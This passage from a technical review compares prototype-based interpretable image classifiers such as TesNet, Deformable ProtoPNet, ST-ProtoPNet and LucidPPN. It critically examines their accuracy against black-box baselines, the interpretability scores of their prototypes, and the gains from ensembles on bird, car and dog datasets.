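PIP-Net has the highest mean accuracy on all four datasets, whereas ProtoPool was ahead of it on birds and cars in the published results. ProtoPool's accuracy on birds is 18 points below the published 85.5%, far more than the 5 to 10 points that Schlinge and colleagues mention. They attribute the shortfall to shorter prototype vectors and to how they handled class imbalance. They don't mention that the published network started from iNaturalist weights, which probably explains much of the difference on birds.

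PIP-Net scores 8 points below its published ResNet-50 result on birds, which Schlinge and colleagues attribute to the coarser grid. That is plausible for small marks such as an eye stripe, but PIP-Net lost only 0.7 points on cars with the same grid. They didn't run PIP-Net with the finer grid, so the explanation is untested. A shortage of training images is not the cause, since each bird network trained on about 6,200, slightly more than in the standard split.

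*ProtoMask* (2025) reports similarly low accuracies for ProtoPNet, 68.6% on birds and 81.9% on cars. Its ProtoPool model for cars has 201 prototypes, the same unusual count as in the re-evaluation, so the two papers probably share a setup and aren't independent confirmation of each other.

### LucidPPN separates color from shape

A PIP-Net prototype shows the user a set of similar patches but not what makes them similar. If all of them show a red chest, the network may be responding to the color, the feather texture or the outline. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) addresses this with two branches. One is a ConvNeXt-Tiny that receives only a grayscale version of the picture. The other receives a version shrunk to the size of the feature grid and processes each cell separately, so it can use the cell's color but nothing about its surroundings.

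Both branches score every prototype at every cell, and LucidPPN multiplies the two scores. For example, a shape match of 0.9 and a color match of 0.3 give 0.27, and the user can see that the mismatch is in the color. Max pooling keeps the highest product for each prototype, and the class score is the average over the class's 12 prototypes. A separate network learns to divide objects into parts from class labels alone, and it guides the training so that a given prototype stands for the same part in every class.

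On birds, LucidPPN reaches 81.5 ± 0.4% accuracy, 2.8 points below PIP-Net with the same type of backbone. On cars it reaches 91.6 ± 0.2%, 3.4 points above PIP-Net. The guidance from object parts is a likely cause of the gain on cars, since Pach and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially without it. Having 12 prototypes per class may also help, since accuracy on cars improved markedly with four or more. Separating color doesn't explain the gain, because the grayscale branch alone is just as accurate on cars (91.7%).

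Color matters for birds, where adding the color branch raises accuracy from 80.4% to 81.8%. The remaining drop in accuracy relative to PIP-Net may arise because the color branch receives only one color per cell and cannot recognise a fine pattern such as yellow streaks on brown.

In return, LucidPPN depends less on color. When Pach and colleagues randomly shifted the hues of the bird pictures while preserving their brightness, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. They also asked 60 people to guess which of two species a network had chosen, based on its explanation. Those who saw LucidPPN's explanations were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for PIP-Net's, a barely statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.044).

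Pach and colleagues compare LucidPPN only with other prototype networks. Its accuracy is 6.9 points lower on birds, but only 0.8 points lower on cars, than that of the plain ConvNeXt-Tiny in *ProtoQuant*. The two models were trained differently, so these gaps may partly reflect training.

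## Do later designs close the gap, and do their prototypes stay interpretable?

TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet and ST-ProtoPNet keep ProtoPNet's separate set of prototypes for each class, but measure similarity and arrange the prototypes in feature space differently. On birds, the main version of each network is more accurate than its reported black-box baseline on every backbone. On cars, TesNet and ST-ProtoPNet roughly match their baselines when the weak VGG backbones are excluded.

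### TesNet puts prototypes at right angles

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) summarises two objections to ProtoPNet from Jiaqi Wang and colleagues, whose retrained baselines were used for ProtoPNet above. The first is that measuring distance implicitly assumes that features form a Gaussian cloud around each prototype, which is too simple for real images. The second is that nothing in ProtoPNet's training guarantees that different prototypes represent different things.

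TesNet gives every prototype *b* a length of 1 and replaces the distance with an inner product:

similarity = *p* · *b* = |*p*| cos θ

Here *p* is the feature vector of an image patch and θ is the angle between *p* and the prototype vector. A patch vector of length 6 at an angle of 15° to the prototype scores 5.8, one of length 3 at the same angle scores 2.9, and any vector at a right angle scores 0. Max pooling and the weighted sum are unchanged.

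Two additional loss terms arrange the prototypes. If the rows of a matrix *B* are the ten prototypes of a class, the orthonormality loss is ‖*BB*ᵀ − *I*‖², which is zero only when all ten are at right angles to each other. The other term pushes classes apart. The ten prototypes of a class span a ten-dimensional subspace, and the distance between the subspaces of two classes is

‖*B*₁ᵀ*B*₁ − *B*₂ᵀ*B*₂‖ / √2

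For orthonormal prototypes, this distance equals √(10 − *s*), where *s* is the sum of the squared inner products over all 100 pairs of prototypes from the two classes. The distance is 0 if the subspaces coincide and about 3.16 if they are completely perpendicular. The prototypes have only 64 or 128 dimensions, so at most 6 or 12 of the 200 species can have mutually perpendicular subspaces. The 10 prototypes within a class can all be perpendicular to each other, and the supplement to the TesNet paper shows prototypes that are nearly uncorrelated, unlike ProtoPNet's.

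The table gives TesNet's accuracy on cropped pictures and its gap to the black-box baselines.

| Backbone | Birds: TesNet | Gap | Cars: TesNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 81.3 | +8.0 | 90.3 | +3.0 |
| VGG-19 | 81.4 | +6.7 | 90.6 | +2.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.8 | +0.6 | 90.9 | −1.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.7 | +1.9 | 92.0 | −0.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 84.8 | +3.0 | 91.9 | −0.1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.6 | +2.5 | 92.6 | +0.1 |

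On cars, the average accuracy loss on the four stronger backbones is 0.6 points, compared with almost 4 points for ProtoPNet. On birds, TesNet leads on every backbone, but its lead on VGG-19 is almost zero when compared with the better-trained plain VGG-19 from the work on post-hoc prototypes.

TesNet's orthonormality loss contributes little to its improvement over ProtoPNet. Jiaqi Wang and colleagues trained TesNet without this loss or the one that pushes class subspaces apart, so that it differed from ProtoPNet mainly in its similarity measure. This version averaged 81.2% accuracy on birds across the six backbones, compared with 78.7% for ProtoPNet. Adding the orthonormality loss raised the average by less than 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on ResNet-152 by 1.3 points. Pushing the class subspaces apart added another 1.6 points. More than half of the total gain of 4.2 points was therefore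 achieved without either loss.

### Deformable ProtoPNet lets parts move

A bird's head and wing change their relative positions when it turns or takes off. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, therefore built each prototype from four or nine parts that can shift separately. With the prototype centred on cell (*a*, *b*), the similarity is

Σ *p*ₘₙ · *z*(*a* + *m* + Δ₁, *b* + *n* + Δ₂)

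The sum runs over the parts, *p*ₘₙ is the vector of the part whose usual place is *m* rows and *n* columns from the centre, and *z* is the image's feature vector at the given position. The offsets Δ₁ and Δ₂, which a small extra layer predicts from the image, move the part away from its usual place. All vectors have length 1/√ρ, where ρ is the number of parts. The sum is therefore the cosine of the angle between the whole prototype and the matched features, and with four parts, each can add at most 0.25. Unlike in TesNet, the strength of the features does not affect the sum.

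Offsets are usually fractions of a cell, so the network has to interpolate between neighbouring vectors. Ordinary averaging would produce a shorter vector, and the similarity would drop for no visual reason. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Donnelly and colleagues average the squared components and take the square root, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and preserves the length of 1.

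During training, they also subtract a margin of 0.1 radians from the angle between an image and every wrong-class prototype. An angle of 1.0 then counts as 0.9, which raises the similarity score, its cosine, from 0.54 to 0.62. The network has to separate the classes more widely to classify the image correctly despite the inflated scores.

Donnelly and colleagues used uncropped bird images and retrained ProtoPNet on them for comparison. Their main paper has no results for cars. The table shows results with ten four-part prototypes per class, and the gap is for the version with movable parts.

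| Backbone | Black box | ProtoPNet | Fixed parts | Movable parts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 75.7 | +4.8 |
| VGG-19 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 76.1 | 76.0 | +4.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 | +7.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 79.2 | 79.6 | +0.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 78.9 | 79.0 | +0.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 81.2 | +1.2 |

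The 7.7-point lead on ResNet-50 may mostly reflect a difference in pretraining. Donnelly and colleagues pretrained that backbone on iNaturalist and all the others on ImageNet. But the black-box ResNet-50's accuracy falls between that of ResNet-34 and ResNet-152, as would be expected if it had been pretrained on ImageNet instead. Apart from the VGG networks, the other leads are at most 1.2 points, and the table doesn't report the spread between runs.

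Movement, the feature that gives the network its name, lets prototypes follow a turning head, but in prototypes with four parts it changes accuracy by at most 0.4 points in either direction. It is therefore not the main reason the network is about 5 points more accurate than ProtoPNet. Movement helps more in prototypes with nine parts, adding 5.9 points on VGG-16 and 4.3 on VGG-19, but these networks are still less accurate than those with four fixed parts. On ResNet-152 and both DenseNets, the nine-part version is also less accurate than the black box. Donnelly and colleagues' implementation may limit the value of movement, since all prototypes centred on the same cell share the same offsets.

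### ST-ProtoPNet adds prototypes near the class boundary

ProtoPNet's separation cost pushes the prototypes of different species apart, so they tend to represent easy cases. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, does the opposite. It bases its decisions on the training examples closest to the boundary between classes. Chong Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, combined both ideas in ST-ProtoPNet. A shared backbone feeds two sets of prototypes, "support" prototypes near the boundary and "trivial" prototypes far from it. Each set produces its own class scores, and the network adds them:

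class score = score from support prototypes + score from trivial prototypes

In one example, a parakeet auklet gets 22.9 points from its support prototypes and 20.3 from its trivial ones, for a total of 43.2.

The similarity measure is TesNet's inner product for cropped images and the cosine for uncropped ones. For every pair of classes, a new loss pulls together the two least similar support prototypes, one from each class. Another new loss pushes apart the most similar pair of trivial prototypes. Both sets of prototypes also keep TesNet's orthonormality loss.

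Chong Wang and colleagues argue that placing the classes' prototypes close together forces the backbone to learn features that distinguish similar species, because an image must still match its own class's prototypes better than the nearby prototypes of other classes. Trivial prototypes, by contrast, sometimes represented backgrounds, such as the sea behind an albatross.

ST-ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class for cropped pictures and 40 for uncropped ones, half of each kind.

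| Backbone | Birds, cropped | Gap | Birds, uncropped | Gap | Cars, cropped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.9 | +9.6 | 81.0 | +10.1 | 91.1 | +3.8 |
| VGG-19 | 83.2 | +8.5 | 80.2 | +8.9 | 91.7 | +3.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 83.5 | +1.3 | 78.2 | +2.2 | 91.4 | −1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 88.0 | +9.3 | – | – |
| ResNet-152 | 84.1 | +3.3 | 81.2 | +2.0 | 92.0 | −0.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.4 | +3.6 | 81.8 | +3.6 | 92.3 | +0.3 |
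| DenseNet-161 | 86.1 | +4.0 | 82.7 | +2.7 | 92.7 | +0.2 |

These are the highest accuracies of the three designs, but the baselines are identical to those in the TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet papers. The comparison is therefore between a 2023 network and black boxes that other groups had trained about two years earlier.

Part of the lead on uncropped birds comes from using more prototypes. With ten prototypes per class, ST-ProtoPNet and TesNet are nearly tied, averaging 79.5% and 79.3% over the seven backbones. Giving the original ProtoPNet 40 prototypes per class instead of ten, with no other design change, raises its average by 2.4 points, but a user then has to study four times as many examples.

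Adding two sets of scores could also improve accuracy by itself, since averaging usually cancels some errors. Chong Wang and colleagues tested this by building networks with the same kind of prototype in both branches. On cropped bird images, the mixed network was slightly more accurate than the network with two support branches, by 0.4 to 0.8 points across all six backbones.

### How much was better tuning?

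Each new design came with new training settings, and a gain in accuracy could come from either. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) tries to separate the two effects. It presents ProtoPNeXt, a common code base in which researchers can combine parts of different prototype networks and tune them all in the same way. The tuning is Bayesian, which means that after each training run, a statistical model predicts which untried settings are likely to work well or be most informative, and the next run uses them.

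For each backbone and design, the search was limited to 12 GPU days, or three calendar days with four networks training at once. It could vary the learning rates, the weights of the loss terms, the number of extra layers and the number of prototypes per class (from 1 to 16). The images were uncropped pictures of birds. One tenth of the official training set was held out as validation images for choosing the settings, so the networks trained on the remaining nine tenths.

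ProtoPNeXt tested three versions: the original ProtoPNet with Euclidean distance, the same network with cosine similarity, and a deformable network with cosine similarity. Cosine similarity gave higher accuracy on all six backbones. Even untuned networks with cosine similarity were more accurate than the best Euclidean networks the search found. The choice of similarity measure therefore mattered more than tuning. This agrees with the TesNet ablation, where switching from distance to inner product improved accuracy more than the two new losses combined.

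The next table shows the networks with the highest validation accuracy. "Rigid" is the original design with cosine similarity. The gap is between this version and the black boxes, and the gain is its improvement over the retrained ProtoPNets of Donnelly and colleagues.

| Backbone | Rigid | Gap to black box | Gain over ProtoPNet | Deformable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.2 | +3.3 | +3.9 | 74.4 |
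| VGG-19 | 74.1 | +2.8 | +1.5 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 74.4 | −1.6 | +2.0 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 86.4 | +7.7 | +5.3 | 85.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.5 | −2.7 | +1.5 | 75.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.7 | +0.7 | +5.3 | 79.1 |

One table in *This Looks Better than That* swaps the VGG and DenseNet labels, so the figures here follow its other tables. The prototype networks were tuned in a 12-day search, while the black boxes are again the published ones and had no such search. Despite its extra tuning, the rigid prototype network is less accurate than the black boxes on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. Movable parts again do not improve accuracy, but the deformable version has more settings to tune and may have needed a longer search.

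Averaged over the same six backbones, the rigid ProtoPNeXt network gains 3.3 points over the original ProtoPNet, and the published Deformable ProtoPNet gains 4.9. Cosine similarity and tuning therefore reproduce about two thirds of Deformable ProtoPNet's improvement, ranging from all of it on ResNet-50 to less than a third on DenseNet-121. The two-thirds estimate is probably somewhat low, because the ProtoPNeXt networks had fewer training images and were selected on only about 600 validation images. With that many images, an accuracy near 80% has a sampling error of 1.6 points, so the selection is noisy. Selecting the best network by test accuracy would raise the share to more than four fifths, but would overstate accuracy.

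With 40 prototypes per class, ST-ProtoPNet gains 7.7 points over the original ProtoPNet on these backbones, more than twice ProtoPNeXt's gain of 3.3. Some of the difference comes from the number of prototypes, since ProtoPNeXt's search stopped at 16 per class and the original ProtoPNet gains about 2.6 points from having 40. If the 2.6 and 3.3 points simply added together, which nobody has tested, about 2 points would remain for ST-ProtoPNet's new losses and other differences to explain.

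*This Looks Better than That* claims state-of-the-art accuracy on two backbones, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. Its networks, chosen by test accuracy, reached 87.0% and 80.9%, but the comparison omits ST-ProtoPNet, which had already reached 88.0% and 82.7%. The figures it lists for Deformable ProtoPNet also match those published for the version with fixed parts. A more modest but more useful result is that a 2019 design with a different similarity measure comes within a few percentage points of its successors.

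### Do prototypes land on the same part?

Higher accuracy would not be worthwhile if it came from prototypes that no longer represent anything specific. Huang and colleagues proposed two scores to check for this, using the 15 labelled body parts in the bird dataset. Both start by placing a 72 × 72 pixel box around the point where a prototype responds most strongly and recording which part labels fall inside.

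The consistency score uses the test images of the prototype's own species. For each body part, it takes the share of these images in which the part lies in the box. A prototype is consistent if this share reaches 80% for at least one part, and the score is the percentage of consistent prototypes:

consistency = (number of prototypes whose best share is at least 0.8) / (number of prototypes)

With 30 test images, a prototype is consistent if its box contains the same part, such as the beak, in at least 24 of them.

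For the stability score, Huang and colleagues add random noise to each image and check whether the box still contains the same parts. The score is the percentage of images for which the parts stay the same, averaged over all prototypes.

Both scores are fairly lenient. The box covers about a tenth of a 224 × 224 image, so on a small bird it can contain the beak, eye and forehead at once. The stability score also counts an image as stable if a prototype responds to the background both with and without noise, because neither box contains any body parts.

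Huang and colleagues tested five networks on five ImageNet-pretrained backbones. The table gives the averages over the backbones in percent.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 71.1 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.1 | 24.2 | 57.6 |
| ProtoPool | 80.7 | 38.7 | 59.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 81.4 | 46.6 | 60.1 |
| TesNet | 83.3 | 54.8 | 63.4 |

All three columns rise together, and Huang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and accuracy increase together. They offer the plausible explanation that if a prototype responds to the head in one picture and the belly in another, the network makes mistakes because it is comparing unrelated parts. They also found that ProtoPNet was more accurate on species with a larger share of consistent prototypes, and that its consistency rose during training. Even so, three quarters of its prototypes failed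 the test.

Five networks are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides consistency. A better similarity measure could raise both consistency and accuracy without one causing the other. The accuracies for ProtoPNet and TesNet are identical to those in the original papers, while Huang and colleagues computed the interpretability scores from their own runs of the released code. The accuracy and interpretability scores in one row may therefore come from different trained copies of a network. The pattern also does not hold across backbones. ProtoPNet's prototypes are most consistent on a VGG-19 backbone (31.6%) and least consistent on ResNet-34 (15.1%), although the ResNet-34 version is more accurate.

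Huang and colleagues' own network provides stronger evidence, because they added its components one at a time. They started from a ProtoPNet with TesNet's inner product and an orthogonality loss, which averaged 83.0% accuracy and 51.5% consistency. They then replaced the last layer, because they had found that the final refit could give a prototype a negative weight for its own class. In the new layer, each class adds up only its own prototypes. This change raised accuracy to 84.1% and consistency to 62.5%. Next they trained the deep feature grid to preserve the spatial pattern of an earlier layer, so that a cell's features would describe the region it covers. Accuracy rose to 84.7% and consistency to 65.9%. Each result is a mean of four runs. In this experiment, better-located prototypes came with higher accuracy.

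ST-ProtoPNet is missing from this comparison. Chong Wang and colleagues instead measured how much of the prototypes' heat maps fell on the bird. With VGG-19 on uncropped pictures, the share was 66% for ST-ProtoPNet, 59% for TesNet, 52% for Deformable ProtoPNet and 49% for ProtoPNet. ST-ProtoPNet's prototypes evidently rely less on background, but a heat map can stay on the bird and still move from head to tail.

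### Tuning for both at once

A second round of ProtoPNeXt searches optimised directly for interpretability as well as accuracy, by maximising a combination of accuracy and a prototype score. This score is the average of consistency, stability and sparsity, and sparsity is higher when the network uses fewer prototypes and parts.

For rigid prototypes, the prototype score rose by 13 to 14 points on DenseNet-161, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, while accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.2 and 0.6 points. For deformable prototypes, the score rose by 3 to 16 points, and the change in accuracy ranged from −0.7 to +1.3 points. *This Looks Better than That* describes this as no sacrifice of accuracy, which slightly overstates the result for the rigid networks, since all three had small losses.

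Because the prototype score is an average of three components, a network could raise it just by using fewer prototypes, without placing any of them better. The main results don't report the components separately, so they can't rule this out. Still, the searches found many networks with nearly the same accuracy but very different prototype scores, a small example of Rudin's Rashomon set. Selecting a network by accuracy alone therefore doesn't ensure that it is interpretable.

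### High accuracy with inconsistent prototypes

*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (CVPR 2025) provides the clearest evidence against a close link. Zhu, Fan and colleagues retrained five earlier networks on vision transformers that had been pretrained on large collections of unlabelled images. They also introduced a method that doesn't learn prototypes by gradient descent.

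Their method first removes background patches, then sorts the remaining patch features of each species into three or five clusters of about equal size, so that no single cluster covers the whole bird. Each prototype is a running average of the patches in its cluster. The prototypes then stay fixed while a new transformer block, inserted into the otherwise frozen backbone, learns to separate the species. An additional loss keeps every patch close to its assigned prototype and away from the other prototypes of its class.

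The table shows accuracy on bird images with five prototypes per class on the larger DINOv2 backbone. Distinctiveness measures how little the boxes of a class's prototypes overlap, and 100% means no overlap. "Huang" is the full network by Huang and colleagues.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88.2 | 1.3 | 63.8 | 12.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 88.1 | 2.8 | 80.4 | 10.3 |
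| ProtoPool | 89.9 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 89.6 |
| TesNet | 90.4 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 81.9 |
| Huang | 90.1 | 67.8 | 74.4 | 72.1 |
| Non-parametric | 90.8 | 66.4 | 83.0 | 94.5 |

ProtoPNet is far more accurate here than with any backbone in Huang and colleagues' test, but hardly any of its prototypes land reliably on the same part. The non-parametric network's consistency is 66%, compared with about 1% for ProtoPNet, yet it is less than 3 points more accurate. The ranking still broadly follows the pattern Huang and colleagues described, but with this backbone, consistency has little to do with accuracy.

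A likely reason is that every patch in a vision transformer can exchange information with every other patch. A patch of empty sky can carry features of the bird, so a prototype can respond there and still help identify the species. In the heat maps, ProtoPNet's strongest responses were mostly scattered across the background, which fits this explanation. PixPNet limits receptive fields to avoid the same problem in convolutional networks. The high stability scores of ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet may come from the loophole for background responses.

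In other comparisons too, the more accurate model has less consistent prototypes. With three prototypes per class instead of five, TesNet's consistency on the DINOv2 backbone drops from 58.6% to 36.3%, while its accuracy rises slightly to 90.7%. On DINO, an older backbone, ProtoPool's prototypes are far more consistent than Deformable ProtoPNet's (37.4% against 1.0%), but its accuracy is 3.6 points lower. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but consistency differences this large are hard to attribute to chance.

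Their ablation shows how a trade-off can arise during training. Before fine-tuning, the non-parametric network had a consistency of 63.7% and an accuracy of 78.0%. Fine-tuning for classification alone raised accuracy to 90.8% but lowered consistency to 55.6%. Adding the loss that ties patches to their prototypes brought consistency back up to 66.4%, with an accuracy of 91.0%. Training for accuracy can thus weaken the match between prototypes and the parts they represented, but in this network, one extra loss term prevented that without reducing accuracy.

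## How much accuracy do ensembles add?

An ensemble combines several separately trained networks into one classifier. Researchers have used ensembles of prototype networks since ProtoPNet, and claims that prototype networks match the best black boxes often depend on them.

### Adding scores

Chen and colleagues combine ProtoPNets that each have their own backbone and prototypes. Each network computes a total score, or logit, for every species. The ensemble adds these scores across networks and predicts the species with the largest sum.

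TesNets combine in the same way. The supplement to *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, the TesNet paper, gives the totals that several networks assigned to one photograph of an evening grosbeak:

| Backbone | Evening grosbeak | White-throated sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 28.8 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 25.4 | 16.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 27.9 | 19.7 |
| Sum | 82.1 | 50.9 |

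All three networks classify this image correctly, so the ensemble does too. If the DenseNet-121 version had instead given the grosbeak 20 points and the sparrow 30, the sums would be 74.2 and 61.2, and the ensemble would still predict a grosbeak. The result would change only if that network scored the sparrow more than 23 points above the grosbeak.

ProtoTrees produce probabilities instead of unbounded scores (logits), so Nauta and colleagues average the predictions of three or five trees, which limits each tree's influence. In an ensemble of three, one tree that is certain of the wrong species cannot outweigh two that each give the right species a probability above 75%. When an ensemble adds logits instead, one network with unusually large scores can outweigh the other two.

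### Why errors partly cancel

Combining networks helps if they make different mistakes. If three networks are each right on 80% of pictures and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of pictures (0.8³) and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). A majority vote would therefore be right on at least 89.6% of pictures.

Real networks gain less from being combined than they would if their errors were independent. They learn from the same training photographs, and a test picture that hides the distinguishing mark is hard for all of them. Chen and colleagues combined three ProtoPNets with accuracies of 78.0%, 79.2% and 80.2% on cropped bird images. With independent errors, a majority vote would reach about 88.8%. The actual ensemble reached 84.8%, so it achieved roughly 60% of the gain over the average member that independent errors would have given.

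The overlap also limits what further networks can add. If the error in each network's score has variance σ², and the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over *n* networks is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Adding networks shrinks only the second term. Going from one network to three removes two thirds of it, and going from three to five removes another 13% of the original. If accuracy rose in proportion, the fourth and fifth networks together would add about a fifth as much as the second and third.

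### Gains on birds, cars and dogs

The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. For ProtoPNet, TesNet and ST-ProtoPNet, the "one network" column shows the average accuracy of the three ensemble members, which have different backbones. For ProtoTree and ProtoPool, it shows the published mean for a single ResNet-50 network.

| Dataset and network | One network | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ProtoPNet, cropped | 79.1 | 84.8 | – |
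| Birds, ProtoPNet, uncropped | 74.3 | 80.8 | – |
| Birds, TesNet, cropped | 83.0 | 86.2 | – |
| Birds, TesNet, uncropped | 79.1 | 83.5 | – |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 82.2 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| Birds, ProtoPool | 85.5 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| Cars, ProtoPNet | – | 91.4 | – |
| Cars, ProtoTree | 86.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| Cars, ProtoPool | 88.9 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Cars, TesNet, uncropped | 89.8 | 93.1 | – |
| Cars, ST-ProtoPNet, cropped | 91.8 | 93.8 | 94.1 |

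An ensemble of three networks is 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points more accurate than a single network. The largest gain is for ProtoPNet on uncropped birds, where networks with accuracies of 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% reach 80.8% together. Going from three networks to five adds between 0.1 and 1.2 points, which is roughly what the formula predicts.

Some of the gains are smaller when an ensemble is compared with its best member instead of its average member. Someone who could use only one network would choose the best one. An ensemble of three ProtoPNets is still 4.6 points more accurate than its best member on cropped birds. But the ensemble of three TesNets beats its DenseNet-121 member by only 1.4 points, and the ensemble of three ST-ProtoPNets beats its DenseNet-121 member by 1.5 points on cars.

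The ProtoTree ensembles gain a lot of accuracy even though all their trees have the same backbone and training data, so a large gain does not require different backbones. Nauta and colleagues suggest that accuracy might increase further with bagging, which trains each tree on a different random sample of the images, or boosting, which trains later trees to correct earlier ones, but they tried neither.

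Networks that are already accurate tend to gain less from being combined. Chong Wang and colleagues report that combining three networks raised accuracy on Stanford Dogs, a set of dog-breed photographs, from 79.7% to 83.6% for ProtoPNet, from 86.5% to 87.1% for Deformable ProtoPNet, and from 87.2% to 88.6% for ST-ProtoPNet. Using five networks added at most another 0.5 points. Better networks leave fewer errors to correct, and the networks probably share more of the errors that remain.

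Some published comparisons between these ensembles are unreliable. Nauta and colleagues write that an ensemble of ProtoTrees outperforms an ensemble of ProtoPNets, but on cars three ProtoTrees are 1.1 points less accurate than three ProtoPNets, and five ProtoTrees are only 0.1 points more accurate than those three. Rymarczyk and colleagues state that three ProtoPools beat five TesNets that have 17 times as many prototypes, but the TesNet paper describes that ensemble as three networks, which reduces the ratio of prototypes to about ten. ST-ProtoPNet's lead over TesNet on cars is also uncertain, because Chong Wang and colleagues trained ST-ProtoPNet on cropped images and the TesNet ensemble used uncropped ones.

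### What would three black boxes score?

Chen and colleagues compare their combined network's 84.8% accuracy with that of published black boxes such as B-CNN, which has 85.1% on cropped birds, and conclude that the combined network is on par with some of the best. But black boxes can form ensembles too, and the table doesn't include an ensemble of the plain backbones.

Chen and colleagues did not compare the ProtoPNet ensemble with an ensemble of plain networks, although they had already trained those networks as baselines and would have needed no further training. The plain VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 reached 75.1%, 82.3% and 80.5%, an average of 79.3%, compared with 79.1% for the ProtoPNets built on the same three backbones. If adding logits helped the plain networks as much as it helped the ProtoPNets, their ensemble would reach about 85% and tie with the ProtoPNet ensemble.

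Even a tie would depend on the choice of backbones. ProtoPNet has its largest lead over its baseline with VGG-19, but plain VGG-19 is weak and would be a poor first choice for an ensemble of plain networks. With ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, the ProtoPNets again average 79.1%, but the baselines average 82.0%. Combining those three plain networks would need to add only 2.8 points to match the published ProtoPNet ensemble.

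The imbalance is easier to see on cars. A single plain ResNet-152 that Jiaqi Wang and colleagues trained on cropped cars reached 92.8%. That is more accurate than ensembles of three ProtoPNets, five ProtoTrees or five ProtoPools, although the ProtoTrees did not use cropped pictures. Only the TesNet and ST-ProtoPNet ensembles do better. The plain ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 average 92.6%, so an ensemble of them would need to gain 1.5 points to match the 94.1% of five ST-ProtoPNets. Every prototype ensemble on cars whose starting accuracy is known gained at least 2.0 points.

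These estimates assume that ensembling improves black boxes about as much as it improves prototype networks, which may be wrong. A ProtoPNet score depends on the single best-matching cell for each prototype, so it could contain more random error than an average over all cells. If so, ensembling would remove more error from prototype networks and narrow the accuracy gap, even against black-box ensembles.

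Work on ordinary convolutional networks indicates that black boxes can benefit from being combined, but that the benefit depends on how much the members differ. *Part-Aware Fine-grained Object Categorization using Weakly Supervised Part Detection Network* (2018) reports that averaging the predictions of three networks, each trained on a different part of the object, raised accuracy "by a large margin". *Fine-Grained Categorization via CNN-Based Automatic Extraction and Integration of Object-Level and Part-Level* (2017) tested ensembles of two to four GoogLeNets, an older convolutional architecture, that all received the same whole images. These were clearly less accurate than ensembles of the same size that received a mixture of whole images and close-ups of the object or its parts. Neither paper includes prototype networks, and no published study seems to have built ensembles of each kind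 under the same conditions.

The ProtoTree paper contains a partial exception, because one of its black boxes for birds, TranSlider, is an ensemble method according to the title of the paper that introduced it. TranSlider's accuracy is 85.8%, compared with 86.6% for three ProtoTrees. But TranSlider is a different method with its own training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prototypes.

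### How long does the explanation become?

Black-box and prototype ensembles need the same extra computation, but a prototype ensemble also gives the user more to read. Three ProtoPNets for birds have 6,000 prototypes, as do three TesNets. Three ProtoTrees have only 605, five have 1,008, and five ProtoPools have 1,010. Five ProtoTrees have about half as many prototypes as one ProtoPNet and are far more accurate than three ProtoPNets, though partly because ProtoTree's backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist.

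Chen and colleagues reply that adding logits preserves the form of the explanation. Each ProtoPNet is like a scoring sheet, and adding the totals is the same as merging the sheets. The merged sheet has 30 prototypes per species instead of 10, but a user reads it the same way. Jiaqi Wang and colleagues go further and write that combining TesNets causes "no loss of interpretability". Rymarczyk and colleagues disagree, and recommend ensembles only to users who would give up interpretability for accuracy.

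The reply is correct that the combined score is still a weighted sum of matches, but the longer sheet does not contain three times as many distinct reasons. In the grosbeak example, every TesNet had learned a prototype for the bird's black and white wings, so the merged sheet lists the wings once for each network. The similarity scores also come from different feature spaces, so a score of 5.5 from one backbone and 4.7 from another does not necessarily mean that the second wing looks less like its prototype.

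This repetition suggests that much of the gain comes from measuring the same parts several times rather than finding new ones. A comparison with larger single networks also supports this. Giving one ProtoPNet 40 prototypes per species instead of ten raised its accuracy on uncropped birds by an average of 2.4 points, while combining three ProtoPNets with a total of 30 prototypes per species raised it by 6.5 points. The two results come from different papers and use different backbones, but the extra prototypes alone probably don't explain the ensemble's gain.

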